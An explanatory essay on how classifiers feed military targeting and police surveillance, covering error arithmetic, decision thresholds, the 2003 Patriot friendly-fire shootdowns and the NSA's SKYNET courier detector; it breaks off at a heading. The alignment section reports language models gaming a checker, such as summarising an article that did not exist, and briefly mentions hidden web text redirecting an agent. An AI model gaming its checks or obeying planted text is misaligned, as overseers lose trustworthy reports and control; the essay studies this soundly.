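# Classifiers in targeting and surveillance: do specification, oversight, calibration and robustness research carry over?

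## How a classifier's score becomes a strike, an arrest or a watchlist entry

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input to a category. The input may be a photograph, a phone record or a person's file, and the category may be "tank", "wanted person" or "member of an armed group". Most classifiers first compute a score, a number that is higher the more the input resembles known examples of the category. Email providers use these scores to filter spam, and banks use them to block suspicious card payments. Armies and police forces use classifiers to pick out vehicles in drone video, to search crowds for wanted people and, in some wars, to propose people for attack.

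Developers build most modern classifiers with machine learning. People label a large set of examples ("tank", "no tank"), and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its scores separate the two groups as well as possible. The operator then sets a threshold, the score at which the system starts flagging cases. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account by the civilian-harm monitor Airwars with the AI Now Institute, describes software that gives each resident of a town a risk score from 1 to 10 for likely membership of an enemy army, with the cut-off at seven. A man named Christo scores seven. The analyst on shift has three minutes to review his social media posts, phone contacts and movements, skips some of the evidence and confirms the rating.

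Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Most of it concerns systems that generate text or act on their own. Classifiers are simpler, and they already help determine who is bombed, arrested or watched. Four ideas from alignment research (specification, oversight, calibration and robustness) seem likely to explain how classifiers go wrong. Testing whether they do requires some knowledge of the chain of decisions around a classifier and the arithmetic of its errors.

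### The military chain

Target nomination means proposing a person, object or place for attack before anyone has approved the attack. The software used for this is usually a decision support system, which gathers data and makes recommendations to the people who formally decide. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, point out that a system for sorting intelligence and a system for nominating targets can make the same mistakes at the same rate. The mistakes matter more in target nomination because the output is used to choose what to attack.

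US joint doctrine divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces the phrase to a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force's chief of staff. The US Army uses a different model (decide, detect, deliver, assess), as the Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* explains, but the six-step description is more common. In the table below, people's duties come mainly from the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, and much of the software's role comes from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain*.

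| Step | What software can do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Detect vehicles, people or unusual activity in video and other sensor data | Commanders set priorities and decide where to point the sensors |
| Fix | Combine data from several sensors to suggest what an object is and where | Staff confirm its identity and location |
| Track | Follow the object through continuous video | Staff keep sensors on it, and return to "fix" if they lose it |
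| Target | Rank targets and suggest a weapon | Staff check the law of war, the rules of engagement, the no-strike list and likely damage to civilians, then obtain approval |
| Engage | Steer some weapons to the target if the radio link fails | Someone confirms that the target is hostile and orders the attack |
| Assess | Help to estimate damage from imagery | Analysts judge whether the attack worked and whether to repeat it |

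In practice the steps overlap. The Air Force usually starts planning 72 to 96 hours ahead for targets it knows about in advance, but the whole sequence may have to fit into minutes for targets that turn up during the day. When an armed drone detects a target itself, finding and fixing happen almost at once, and the approval that follows may be short. The Air Force acknowledges that compressing the cycle increases risk because it leaves less time for coordination. Ukraine's ministry treats the time from detection to strike as the primary measure of effectiveness. It reports that coordinating a fire mission by hand used to take 15 to 20 minutes or longer, and describes AI's main contribution as shortening each step.

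A wrong label can go uncorrected through several steps of this chain. The "target" step begins with an object that staff have already identified, and much of the work there is choosing a weapon, checking what else is nearby and checking whether the place is on a protected list. Staff confirm identity at "fix" and again at "engage". These confirmations are most useful when they draw on separate evidence, because two that rely on the same classifier's output amount to one check.

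In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper wrote, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). Ukraine's ministry makes the same commitment. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang caution in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024) that having a human "in the loop" does not guarantee any particular quality of judgement. Experimenters have since been able to measure this.

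### The police chain

The police counterpart has five steps: collect, match, flag, stop and detain. Live facial recognition goes through all five. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, the official guidance for British forces that use the technology, describes the technical part.

Officers first compile a watchlist of images and choose where to put the camera. The camera films passers-by, and software detects each face and converts it into a template, a set of numbers describing its features. The software compares this template with the template of each watchlist image and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score passes the threshold, the system sends an alert, and an officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person. The Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy*, which covers Immigration Enforcement, calls this judgement adjudication. An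 officer who approaches talks to the person and may make an arrest. British Transport Police (2026) commit in their policy to having a human decide whether to engage and what follows.

A police stop can expose a false alert before much harm follows, because the person stopped can give a name, show a document and walk away. The military chain has no such stage before an air strike.

A classifier's score can also put someone on a watchlist without prompting any immediate action. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe systems that estimate, from a person's contacts, whether that person has links to a terrorist organisation, or how senior they are within it. If a high score puts the person on a watchlist, other software may then search for their face or phone. An officer who receives an alert checks whether this is the person on the list, and no longer considers whether the person belongs on it.

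### Counting the errors

Suppose that a government scores 1,000,000 people to find the 10,000 who belong to an armed group (all figures here are invented). The base rate, the share of people scored who belong to the group, is 1%. The classifier flags 80% of the members, so its miss rate, the share of members it does not flag, is 20%. Its false positive rate, the share of non-members it flags, is 1%.

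| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Non-members | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| Total | 17,900 | 982,100 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged people who belong to the group. Here it is 8,000 out of 17,900, or about 45%. More than half of the flags are wrong, even though the system flags only 1% of non-members, because non-members outnumber members 99 to 1. That 1% is 9,900 people, more than the 8,000 members the system flags by catching 80% of them.

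Writing b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false positive rate, the general formula is:

precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

With the same classifier and only 1,000 members in the million, precision falls to about 7%. On a test set split evenly between members and non-members, it would be almost 99%. A developer could truthfully report the 99% figure, but a commander would learn almost nothing from it about how many flags would be correct in use. The problem is worst when an agency searches a whole population for a few people, as the US National Security Agency reportedly did among phone users in Pakistan.

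Overall accuracy misleads even more. The classifier in the example classifies 98.8% of the people correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would classify 99% correctly. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, explain that ordinary learning methods, which try to minimise the number of errors, tend towards this useless result when the category sought is rare.

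Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The UK government's *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) explains that a lower setting produces more matches, including more wrong ones, while a higher setting lets more wanted people walk past. To reach 90% precision in the example while still finding 80% of the members, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%. Raising the threshold alone would rarely achieve that, because the system would also miss more members. Someone judging a system therefore needs both error rates and the base rate. Ukraine's ministry reports that its Avengers platform identifies 70% of enemy military equipment in real time. If that figure is accurate, the platform misses 30%, but the figure does not show how many of its detections are wrong.

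### Four ideas from alignment research

Specification concerns the gap between what designers ask for and what they want. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave language models a set of tasks in separate files, one of which was empty. The models had information that a checking program would test only whether every task had an answer in the right format. In one run, the file for an article-summary task was empty, and the model summarised an article that did not exist. Every model in the study exploited such flaws in most of the eight settings. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), such behaviour often optimises the objective exactly as the designers specified it.

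A classifier's specification is the target that its labels, criteria and threshold together define. Suppose a police force wants to find burglars and trains a classifier on people its officers have arrested for burglary. Because the labels record arrests rather than burglaries, the classifier will find people who resemble past arrestees, and it will reproduce any habit the force has of patrolling some districts and neglecting others.

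For generative models and agents, **oversight** is largely a problem of scale. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard definitions of "scalable oversight": making effective use of limited human oversight in training (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) and supervising systems that may outperform people at the task (Bowman and colleagues, 2022). A coding agent that writes more in an hour than a programmer can read in a day raises both difficulties. One proposed remedy is debate, in which AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026). In tests summarised in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate did better than rival methods, but every method's success rate fell as the overseen system grew stronger. *Comprehension Audits* adds that no one has documented a leading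 AI company using such a method in production.

An officer reviewing a classifier's flags can compare two photographs, and an analyst with a spare day could have looked into Christo's life with some care. Oversight here means people's practical ability to notice a wrong output and stop others from acting on it, and reviewers lack the time and independent evidence to do this. At three minutes each, the 17,900 flags in the example would take 895 hours to review. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than its accuracy warrants.

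**Calibration** is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated chatbot says it is 90% sure of each of a hundred answers, about ninety should be correct. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that commercial language models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Accuracy does not guarantee calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

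The same definition of calibration applies to classifiers, so nine in ten of the cases scored 0.9 should be correct. But many scores are not probabilities. A face recognition system's similarity score measures how alike two templates are. The chance that an alert is right also depends on how many people from the watchlist walk past the camera, which the score does not reflect. Christo's seven out of ten is not a probability either, though an analyst could easily read it as 70%.

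**Robustness** means keeping performance when conditions change or an opponent tries to deceive the system. Changed conditions cause distribution shift, in which the data a system receives in use differ from the data developers used to build and test it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists robustness to this shift among the "concrete problems" that Amodei and colleagues set out in 2016. An agent trained to book flights on one website may press the wrong button after a redesign, and hidden text on a hostile page may redirect the agent.

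For a classifier, the change might be snow, a new camera angle or a net over a tank. A large training set does not guarantee that the classifier will handle such changes. The makers of South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile trained its image recognition on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this is less than ten hours of film and question whether that is enough for a weapon. The frame count also doesn't show how many kinds of terrain, weather and camouflage the frames cover.

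### From a probability to a decision

Even a perfectly calibrated score does not settle whether to act. That depends also on how bad each kind of error is. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general rule, and Ling and Sheng give a simpler form of it. Let p be the probability that a flag is right, C_FP the cost of acting on a wrong flag, and C_FN the cost of failing to act on a right one. Correct decisions count as zero. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and holding back has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice only if:

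p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

When the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), so p must exceed 0.9. The threshold falls below 0.5 when a miss is the worse error. In Ling and Sheng's example, failing to search a passenger who carries a bomb is far worse than searching an innocent one. If it were 99 times as bad, a probability of just over 1% would justify the search.

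The right threshold therefore depends on the action, and a score that justifies a second look may fall far short of justifying an attack. In the six-step chain, a wrong flag at "find" wastes some sensor time, so a low threshold makes sense there. A list drawn up at that threshold becomes dangerous if people later treat it as a list of targets. In the example above, precision was 45%. If a wrongful strike counts as nine times as harmful as a missed target, striking everyone on the list would cause 89,100 units of harm from wrongful strikes, while striking no one would cause 8,000 from missed targets.

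Elkan notes that costs need not be money. The Air Force tells commanders to make a similar comparison without numbers, balancing the risk to non-combatants, among other dangers, against the risk of not attacking in time. The figure of nine is a moral judgement that the formula cannot supply. The harm from a mistake also varies, since a strike on a full apartment block does more harm than one on a lone truck. The simple rule also leaves out a third option, to wait and look again.

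All of this assumes that p is calibrated. Suppose that a system reports 0.95 for a group of people of whom only 60% are members. A commander who follows the rule will strike. Each strike then has an expected harm of 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, compared with 0.6 for holding back, so following the rule does six times as much harm as never firing. Elkan describes this known fault in naive Bayesian classifiers, a common type, whose probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1 although they tend to rank cases in the right order. Ling and Sheng add that a correct ranking can be enough if developers search for the best cut-off on examples whose true labels they know. Methods for repairing calibration generally need such examples too, and they are hard to get in a war.

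A change in the base rate alone can make a well-calibrated classifier miscalibrated. Elkan proved that when the share of true members changes and everything else stays the same, the odds of membership change in proportion to the odds of the base rate. Suppose developers train a classifier on equal numbers of members and non-members, and nine in ten of the people it scores at 0.9 are members. In a population where 1% are members, the same score corresponds to a probability of about 8%. An operator who knows both base rates can easily correct the score, but without that correction, 0.9 may appear to meet a threshold that the actual probability does not.

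Alignment researchers now work mostly on systems that pursue objectives, and they worry partly that such a system may game its tests or mislead the people who check it. A classifier has no goals and cannot deceive anyone. Which of the ideas of specification, oversight, calibration and robustness still apply to it?

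## The Patriot missile system's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's ground-based air defence system, made by Raytheon. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and a group of missile launchers. Its computer uses rules that engineers wrote by hand, not machine learning, to label whatever the radar detects. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The system had labelled both friendly aircraft as enemy missiles. Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on it, but nobody was hurt.

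The evidence is much better for the Tornado than for the F/A-18. The main source on the Tornado is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry. The inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and witness statements from the UK and the US. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, looked at all three incidents, but only a short summary of its report is public. Accounts of the F/A-18 incident conflict, and few records exist. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004), a television journalist who had travelled with the Patriot battalion involved, reported that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working.

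### How Patriot labelled a track

The Patriot's computer groups each series of radar detections that it attributes to one object into a track. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study of accidents by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the computer labels each track as friend, unknown or hostile based on its location, speed, electronic emissions and answer to a radio challenge. To recognise missiles, it also compares the flight profile (broadly, speed, height and path) with programmed criteria. In semi-automatic mode, the computer then ranks the threats and an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, it launches unless an operator stops it.

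In the radio challenge, called identification friend or foe (IFF), the battery sends a signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies with a code. Coalition aircraft in Iraq all used an unencrypted code called Mode 1, and there was also an encrypted code, Mode 4. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken. Under Patriot's rules, silence was still one sign of an enemy missile.

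The number of friendly aircraft over Iraq made a missing transponder reply even weaker evidence of a threat. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days, and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles engaged by Patriot. If transponders had failed on one sortie in a hundred (an invented figure), 410 friendly flights would have given no reply, about 46 for every missile engaged. Only the other criteria could have distinguished those flights from missiles.

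### The Tornado

Patriot's task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but its crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions. The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. local time. As it began its descent, at about 18,000 feet, its flight profile met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Ministry of Defence summary calls these criteria "very broad". They were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide rather than the known threat from Iraq.

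Identification friend or foe (IFF) should have corrected the label. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, and a reply from the Tornado would have prevented the launch, but none came. The inquiry concluded that the aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The navigator had checked the switches at the proper times. The battery could not use Mode 1 because it had no codes loaded, though Mode 1 would have helped only if the transponder could still reply in that mode.

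The Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and they had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had had that picture. Waiting alone might have prevented the attack, since the system would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's path changed. The crew fired, and the missile killed both men aboard the Tornado.

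US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports its finding that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. The RAF inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, crew training and the planning of air routes. The RAF's list is more convincing because some transponders will always fail, and an air defence system needs another safeguard against targeting an aircraft that, like the Tornado, is flying at the published speed and height for its return.

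### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the Army's research on Patriot operators after the war, writes in *Patriot Wars* that they had batteries leave their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

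On 2 April, according to Hawley, electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of military software accidents, explains that Patriot radars close to one another could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. An officer at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the order set off a launch. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

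US Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). According to Central Command's summary, two batteries and the command centre all mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, and the command centre ordered the launch. Each report made the operators at the other posts more confident. The two accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire. If Hawley and Ding are right about the interference, though, the matching reports had a common cause and were much weaker confirmation than they seemed.

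Operators also had a way to check the object's speed, but the interceptors launched before anyone used it. According to Riggs's unnamed Army sources, pressing a tab on the console would have shown whether the object was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft.

### Three separate faults

The Tornado was misclassified because of a failure of specification. The computer correctly applied its engineers' criteria, but these covered far more than the missiles Iraq might fire. Tighter criteria would have carried some risk of missing a real missile with an unusual flight path, but the RAF inquiry judged that they should have been "much tauter". The fault arose in hand-written rules, without any training data or learned weights. These rules made the fault easier to find afterwards, because investigators could compare the criteria with the known threat. With a learned classifier, they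 would probably have had to infer from many test cases what it classified as a missile.

The F/A-18 case fits distribution shift better than broad criteria, which do not explain it if the track was false to begin with. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, where the airspace is crowded and objects are harder to identify. Its operators had also adapted to the wrong conditions. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that officers' skills in following other air traffic had decayed over twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles. Soldiers told Riggs that they had never seen false missile tracks like these before they reached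 Kuwait, and Raytheon's trainer there could not reproduce them for practice.

Better testing might not have saved the aircraft, because tests had already exposed several of the weaknesses. The Army briefing noted that too few aircraft had been positively identified in exercises in the region. The Defense Science Board had seen Mode 4 perform poorly in many training exercises and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. According to Ding, operational testers had also found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the problem nor included it in operator training. A battery in Jordan had trouble with false tracks before the invasion, but according to an internal Army report that Riggs cites, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

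Ding blames the way the Army bought software. Raytheon worked through fixed stages, from requirements to design to testing, and drew on soldiers' experience only near the end, when redesign was slow and expensive. This is a better explanation for why known faults went unfixed than the theory that the accidents were unforeseeable, although the ghost tracks may have been hard to predict.

Oversight failed as well. The Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. CSET describes the result as automation bias, which experiments have since measured in other settings. It notes that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the wrong label. US policy required "positive human control" over such systems, but Hawley writes that nobody had clearly defined the term and that in practice a person at the console could satisfy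 it.

It is less clear whether better crews would have helped much. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. Ding doubts that even experienced crews could have reduced the risk substantially, given how little time and information they had to override a label. The best evidence is an incident that Riggs's sources described. About 100 miles south of the battery that fired, another Patriot crew saw the symbol for the second F/A-18 in the formation change from an unknown object to a missile. They had orders to launch, but because they were further back, they had time to study the flight data, and they held their fire. If the sources are right, operators could catch this error when they had more time and checked the flight data instead of relying on the symbol.

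Distrusting the machine is not enough to prevent such errors either. The US Navy puts more emphasis on human judgement in running Aegis, a similar system, yet in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes used it to shoot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. Ding traces part of the confusion to a display that did not show how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to calculate it in their heads or on paper during combat.

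### The case for fast automatic fire

The Army had good reason to want speed. In a saturation attack, many ballistic missiles arrive at once, and operators who checked every track would soon fall behind. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation in those conditions and warns that operators can also trust a system too little. Failing to stop a missile can kill many people. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia.

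The decision rule from the previous section shows how strong this argument is. If only deaths count, and a wrong launch kills two people, as the one at the Tornado did, while failing to fire at a real missile kills 28, the threshold is 2/(2 + 28). A 7% chance that the track is a real missile would then justify firing. Nine of Patriot's eleven engagements in Iraq were against real ballistic missiles, a far higher share than 7%, and none of those missiles did any damage. The two shootdowns also amount to only about one for every 20,000 coalition sorties.

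These totals combine two different labels. Ten of the eleven engagements were against supposed ballistic missiles, and nine of those ten targets were real ballistic missiles. The only engagement against a supposed anti-radiation missile hit the Tornado. One case is too few to estimate an error rate, but the good record against ballistic missiles is very weak evidence of how reliable the anti-radiation missile label is. Waiting for a second look is dangerous when dozens of missiles are arriving, but may be much less so when there is a single doubtful track. The Defense Science Board similarly accepted that heavy missile attacks would need a largely automatic system, but found that design a poor match for a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

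### What changed afterwards

The first reform came after Patriot shot down the F/A-18. The US Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask, so in Hawley's view this put Patriot out of action. Iraq happened not to fire any more ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

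Later changes addressed the faults more directly. The Army upgraded the software and displays, added checks on launch decisions and used incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews how to question the system's labels. The Defense Science Board called for fixing Mode 4 and for safe corridors for returning aircraft. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of transponder failure. The wider warning would have addressed the fault that the Tornado's crew could not see.

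Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army now accepts that the system is sometimes wrong. But he found that training was not much longer and that operators still moved to other jobs before they were truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the test script. Ding adds that the reforms largely did not change how the Army buys software.

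The Navy had similar trouble in December 2024. Janes reported that the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and that both aviators ejected safely. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that investigators recorded several kinds of IFF failure and that the sailors on watch did not clearly understand which identification functions were working.

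## An NSA program that scored phone users in Pakistan

SKYNET was a program of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that searched Pakistani phone records for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. The NSA had good reason to look for couriers, since the CIA found Osama bin Laden's hiding place by tracking one through phone calling patterns. SKYNET's courier detector learned from examples, at first only seven, rather than using rules that engineers wrote by hand, as Patriot did.

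Almost everything the public knows about the program comes from two sets of slides that Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept (2015) published. The main set, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), describes an experiment whose results the analysts called preliminary. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how the agency used the program.

### From phone records to a score

The NSA obtained call records in bulk from Pakistan's major phone companies. This metadata shows which phones were in contact, when, and near which cell towers, but not what anyone said. The second set of slides, in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), lists habits that analysts found suspicious, such as only receiving calls, often changing SIM cards or handsets, and often switching the phone off. The courier detector was one tool among several, and the plan called for a "human in the loop" to evaluate reports of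 suspicious travel.

For the detector, analysts described each phone by 80 features, numbers that summarised its travel, contacts and daily routine. One feature was the number of different cell towers the phone had used, because the known couriers travelled more than typical phone users.

The analysts first averaged the couriers' features and scored every other phone by how close it was to that average. In early tests, they could set a threshold at which the miss rate and the false positive rate (the "false alarm rate" in the slides) were both between 10% and 20%. The method did much worse when they compared the couriers' phones only with others that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan. Those were the phones the NSA wanted to search, so the earlier comparison had been too easy.

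They then used a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. A made-up example is whether a phone used more than 30 cell towers in a week and, if so, whether it made fewer than two calls a day. Each path through the questions ends in a label, either "courier" or "not a courier". Training builds each tree from a different random part of the data so that the trees make different mistakes. The phone's score is the share of trees that label it "courier".

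### Hiding one courier at a time

The analysts had seven known examples, each a phone number paired with a SIM card. These were too few to set some aside for testing, so they used cross-validation. They hid each pair in turn, trained the forest on the other six and a sample of ordinary phones, and checked how high the hidden pair scored. To measure false alarms, they used 100,000 randomly chosen phone identifiers and assumed that none belonged to a courier. They also ran the detector on about 55 million identifiers, covering every phone seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan and Afghanistan.

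To get more training examples, they searched the agency's intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. The slides give these results:

| Method | False alarm rate at a 50% miss rate | Already-monitored numbers in the top 500 | Already-monitored numbers in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order (chance) | 50% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
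| Closeness to the average courier | 20% | Not given | Not given |
| Random forest, seven known pairs | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, with the added numbers | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

The last two columns come from the search of 55 million. They are the best evidence that the forest had learned something useful, since 21 monitored numbers in the top 500 is about 33 times as many as expected by chance. But the NSA monitored many people who were not couriers. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list includes members of Pakistan's spy agency and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". The count may also be partly circular, because the added training numbers came from the NSA's own reports. The agency may already have been monitoring some of them, and it is unclear whether the analysts left those out of the count.

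One result, the mean reciprocal rank, worsened from 1/9.9 to 1/14 when the analysts added the extra numbers to the training set. This measure is the average of 1 divided by each hidden courier's rank, so a courier in second place contributes 1/2 and one in thousandth place contributes almost nothing. If the average covers all seven pairs, a forest that ranked one courier second and the other six very low would also score about 1/14. The closing slide shows the 0.008% false alarm rate from the larger training set alongside a mean reciprocal rank of about 1/10 from the smaller one.

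### How many flags would be right

A false alarm rate of 0.18% across 55 million phones is 99,000 people, a figure that Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* and other outlets reported. At 0.008% it is 4,400. Precision also depends on the base rate of couriers, which the slides do not give. Assume, purely for illustration, that there were 1,000 couriers and that the detector found half of them:

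- at 0.18%, precision is 500 / (500 + 99,000), or about 0.5%
- at 0.008%, precision is 500 / (500 + 4,400), or about 10%

A list on which one name in ten is right could help analysts decide whom to look at next. But 10% is far below the 90% needed for a strike under the earlier rule for weighing errors, if a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed target.

The figures of 99,000 and 4,400 follow from a threshold at which the detector misses half the couriers. They are not counts of people whom the NSA labelled as terrorists, and the slides do not show that anyone used that threshold. The analysts reported on the top 100 and the top 500.

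### Why seven couriers are too few

The rate of 0.008% amounts to eight phones out of 100,000, and the threshold behind it is just as fragile. To miss half of the seven couriers, the analysts had to set the threshold at about the middle courier's score, so one person's phone habits largely determined the result. Even if the seven were a random sample, the threshold could plausibly find anywhere from 18% to 82% of all couriers. The seven pairs may also have belonged to fewer than seven people. If one man used two SIM cards, hiding one would have left a close copy of it in the training data.

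Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, made a similar objection, that there were too few "known terrorists" to train and test the model. According to Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, he added that the NSA's assessment would be worthless if it had used the same records for training and testing. The second criticism doesn't apply to the couriers, because the analysts left each one out of the training data before testing on it. It may apply to the 100,000 ordinary phones, since it's unclear from the slides whether the analysts kept separate ones for testing. If they didn't, the trees had already learned to classify those phones as non-couriers, and the measured false alarm rate was too low.

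The NSA also had no confirmed non-couriers. It had a few known couriers and millions of people about whom it knew nothing, a situation that researchers call positive-unlabelled learning. The usual approach is to treat everyone unlabelled as a non-member. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, explain that this can still produce an excellent ranking but gives biased error rates, because some of the supposed false alarms are real members. They also show how to correct the bias. With b and m again standing for the base rate and the miss rate, and u for the share of unlabelled people whom the classifier flags:

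false positive rate = [u − b(1 − m)] / (1 − b)

precision = b(1 − m) / u

The NSA measured u as 0.008%, but the corrections also require b. Without b, the test result is compatible with almost any precision. With 1,000 couriers among the 55 million, the true false positive rate would be about 0.007% and precision would be about 11%, slightly higher than in the simple calculation above. With 100 couriers, precision would be about 1%. With 8,800, it would be 100%, because every flagged phone would belong to a courier.

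The miss rate is no more certain. *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Claesen, De Smet and colleagues, 2015) shows that performance can be estimated from known members alone, but the method needs many of them for a precise estimate and assumes they are a random sample of all members. The seven couriers the NSA had already found may have been less careful than the rest. The extra training numbers probably made this problem worse, because the analysts kept only those with "interesting" travel. The forest learned more from them about couriers who fitted the analysts' expectations, but nothing about those who rarely moved or left their phones at home.

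The NSA could have estimated precision more directly by investigating a random sample of the phones that the detector flagged. If 10 out of 100 had belonged to couriers, precision would have been roughly 10%, whatever the base rate. This would not have shown how many couriers the detector missed, and the NSA would have needed a reliable way to establish who was a courier.

### A ranking is not a probability

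All the results in the slides depend only on the order in which the detector ranked the phones, so they cannot show whether the scores were calibrated. Suppose three phones score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Squaring every score gives 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. The order has not changed, so the mean reciprocal rank, the number of monitored phones in the top 100 and the false alarm rate at a 50% miss rate all stay the same. Yet someone who read the scores as probabilities would now think the second phone probably did not belong to a courier. Jain and colleagues note that the standard curves for evaluating classifiers have the same limitation.

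There is little reason to expect that the scores were calibrated. If 80% of the trees vote "courier", the phone's score is 0.8, but it does not follow that 80% of phones with that score belong to couriers. The votes depend partly on the mix of couriers and other people in the training data, which need not match the mix in Pakistan. To convert scores into probabilities, the analysts would have had to group phones with similar scores and find out how many in each group belonged to couriers, but seven known couriers were far too few for that.

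An analyst with time to examine 100 phones can use a ranking to pick the top 100 without knowing any probabilities. But some phone has to come first even if nobody on the list is a courier, so a high rank alone cannot justify a strike.

### The journalist near the top of the list

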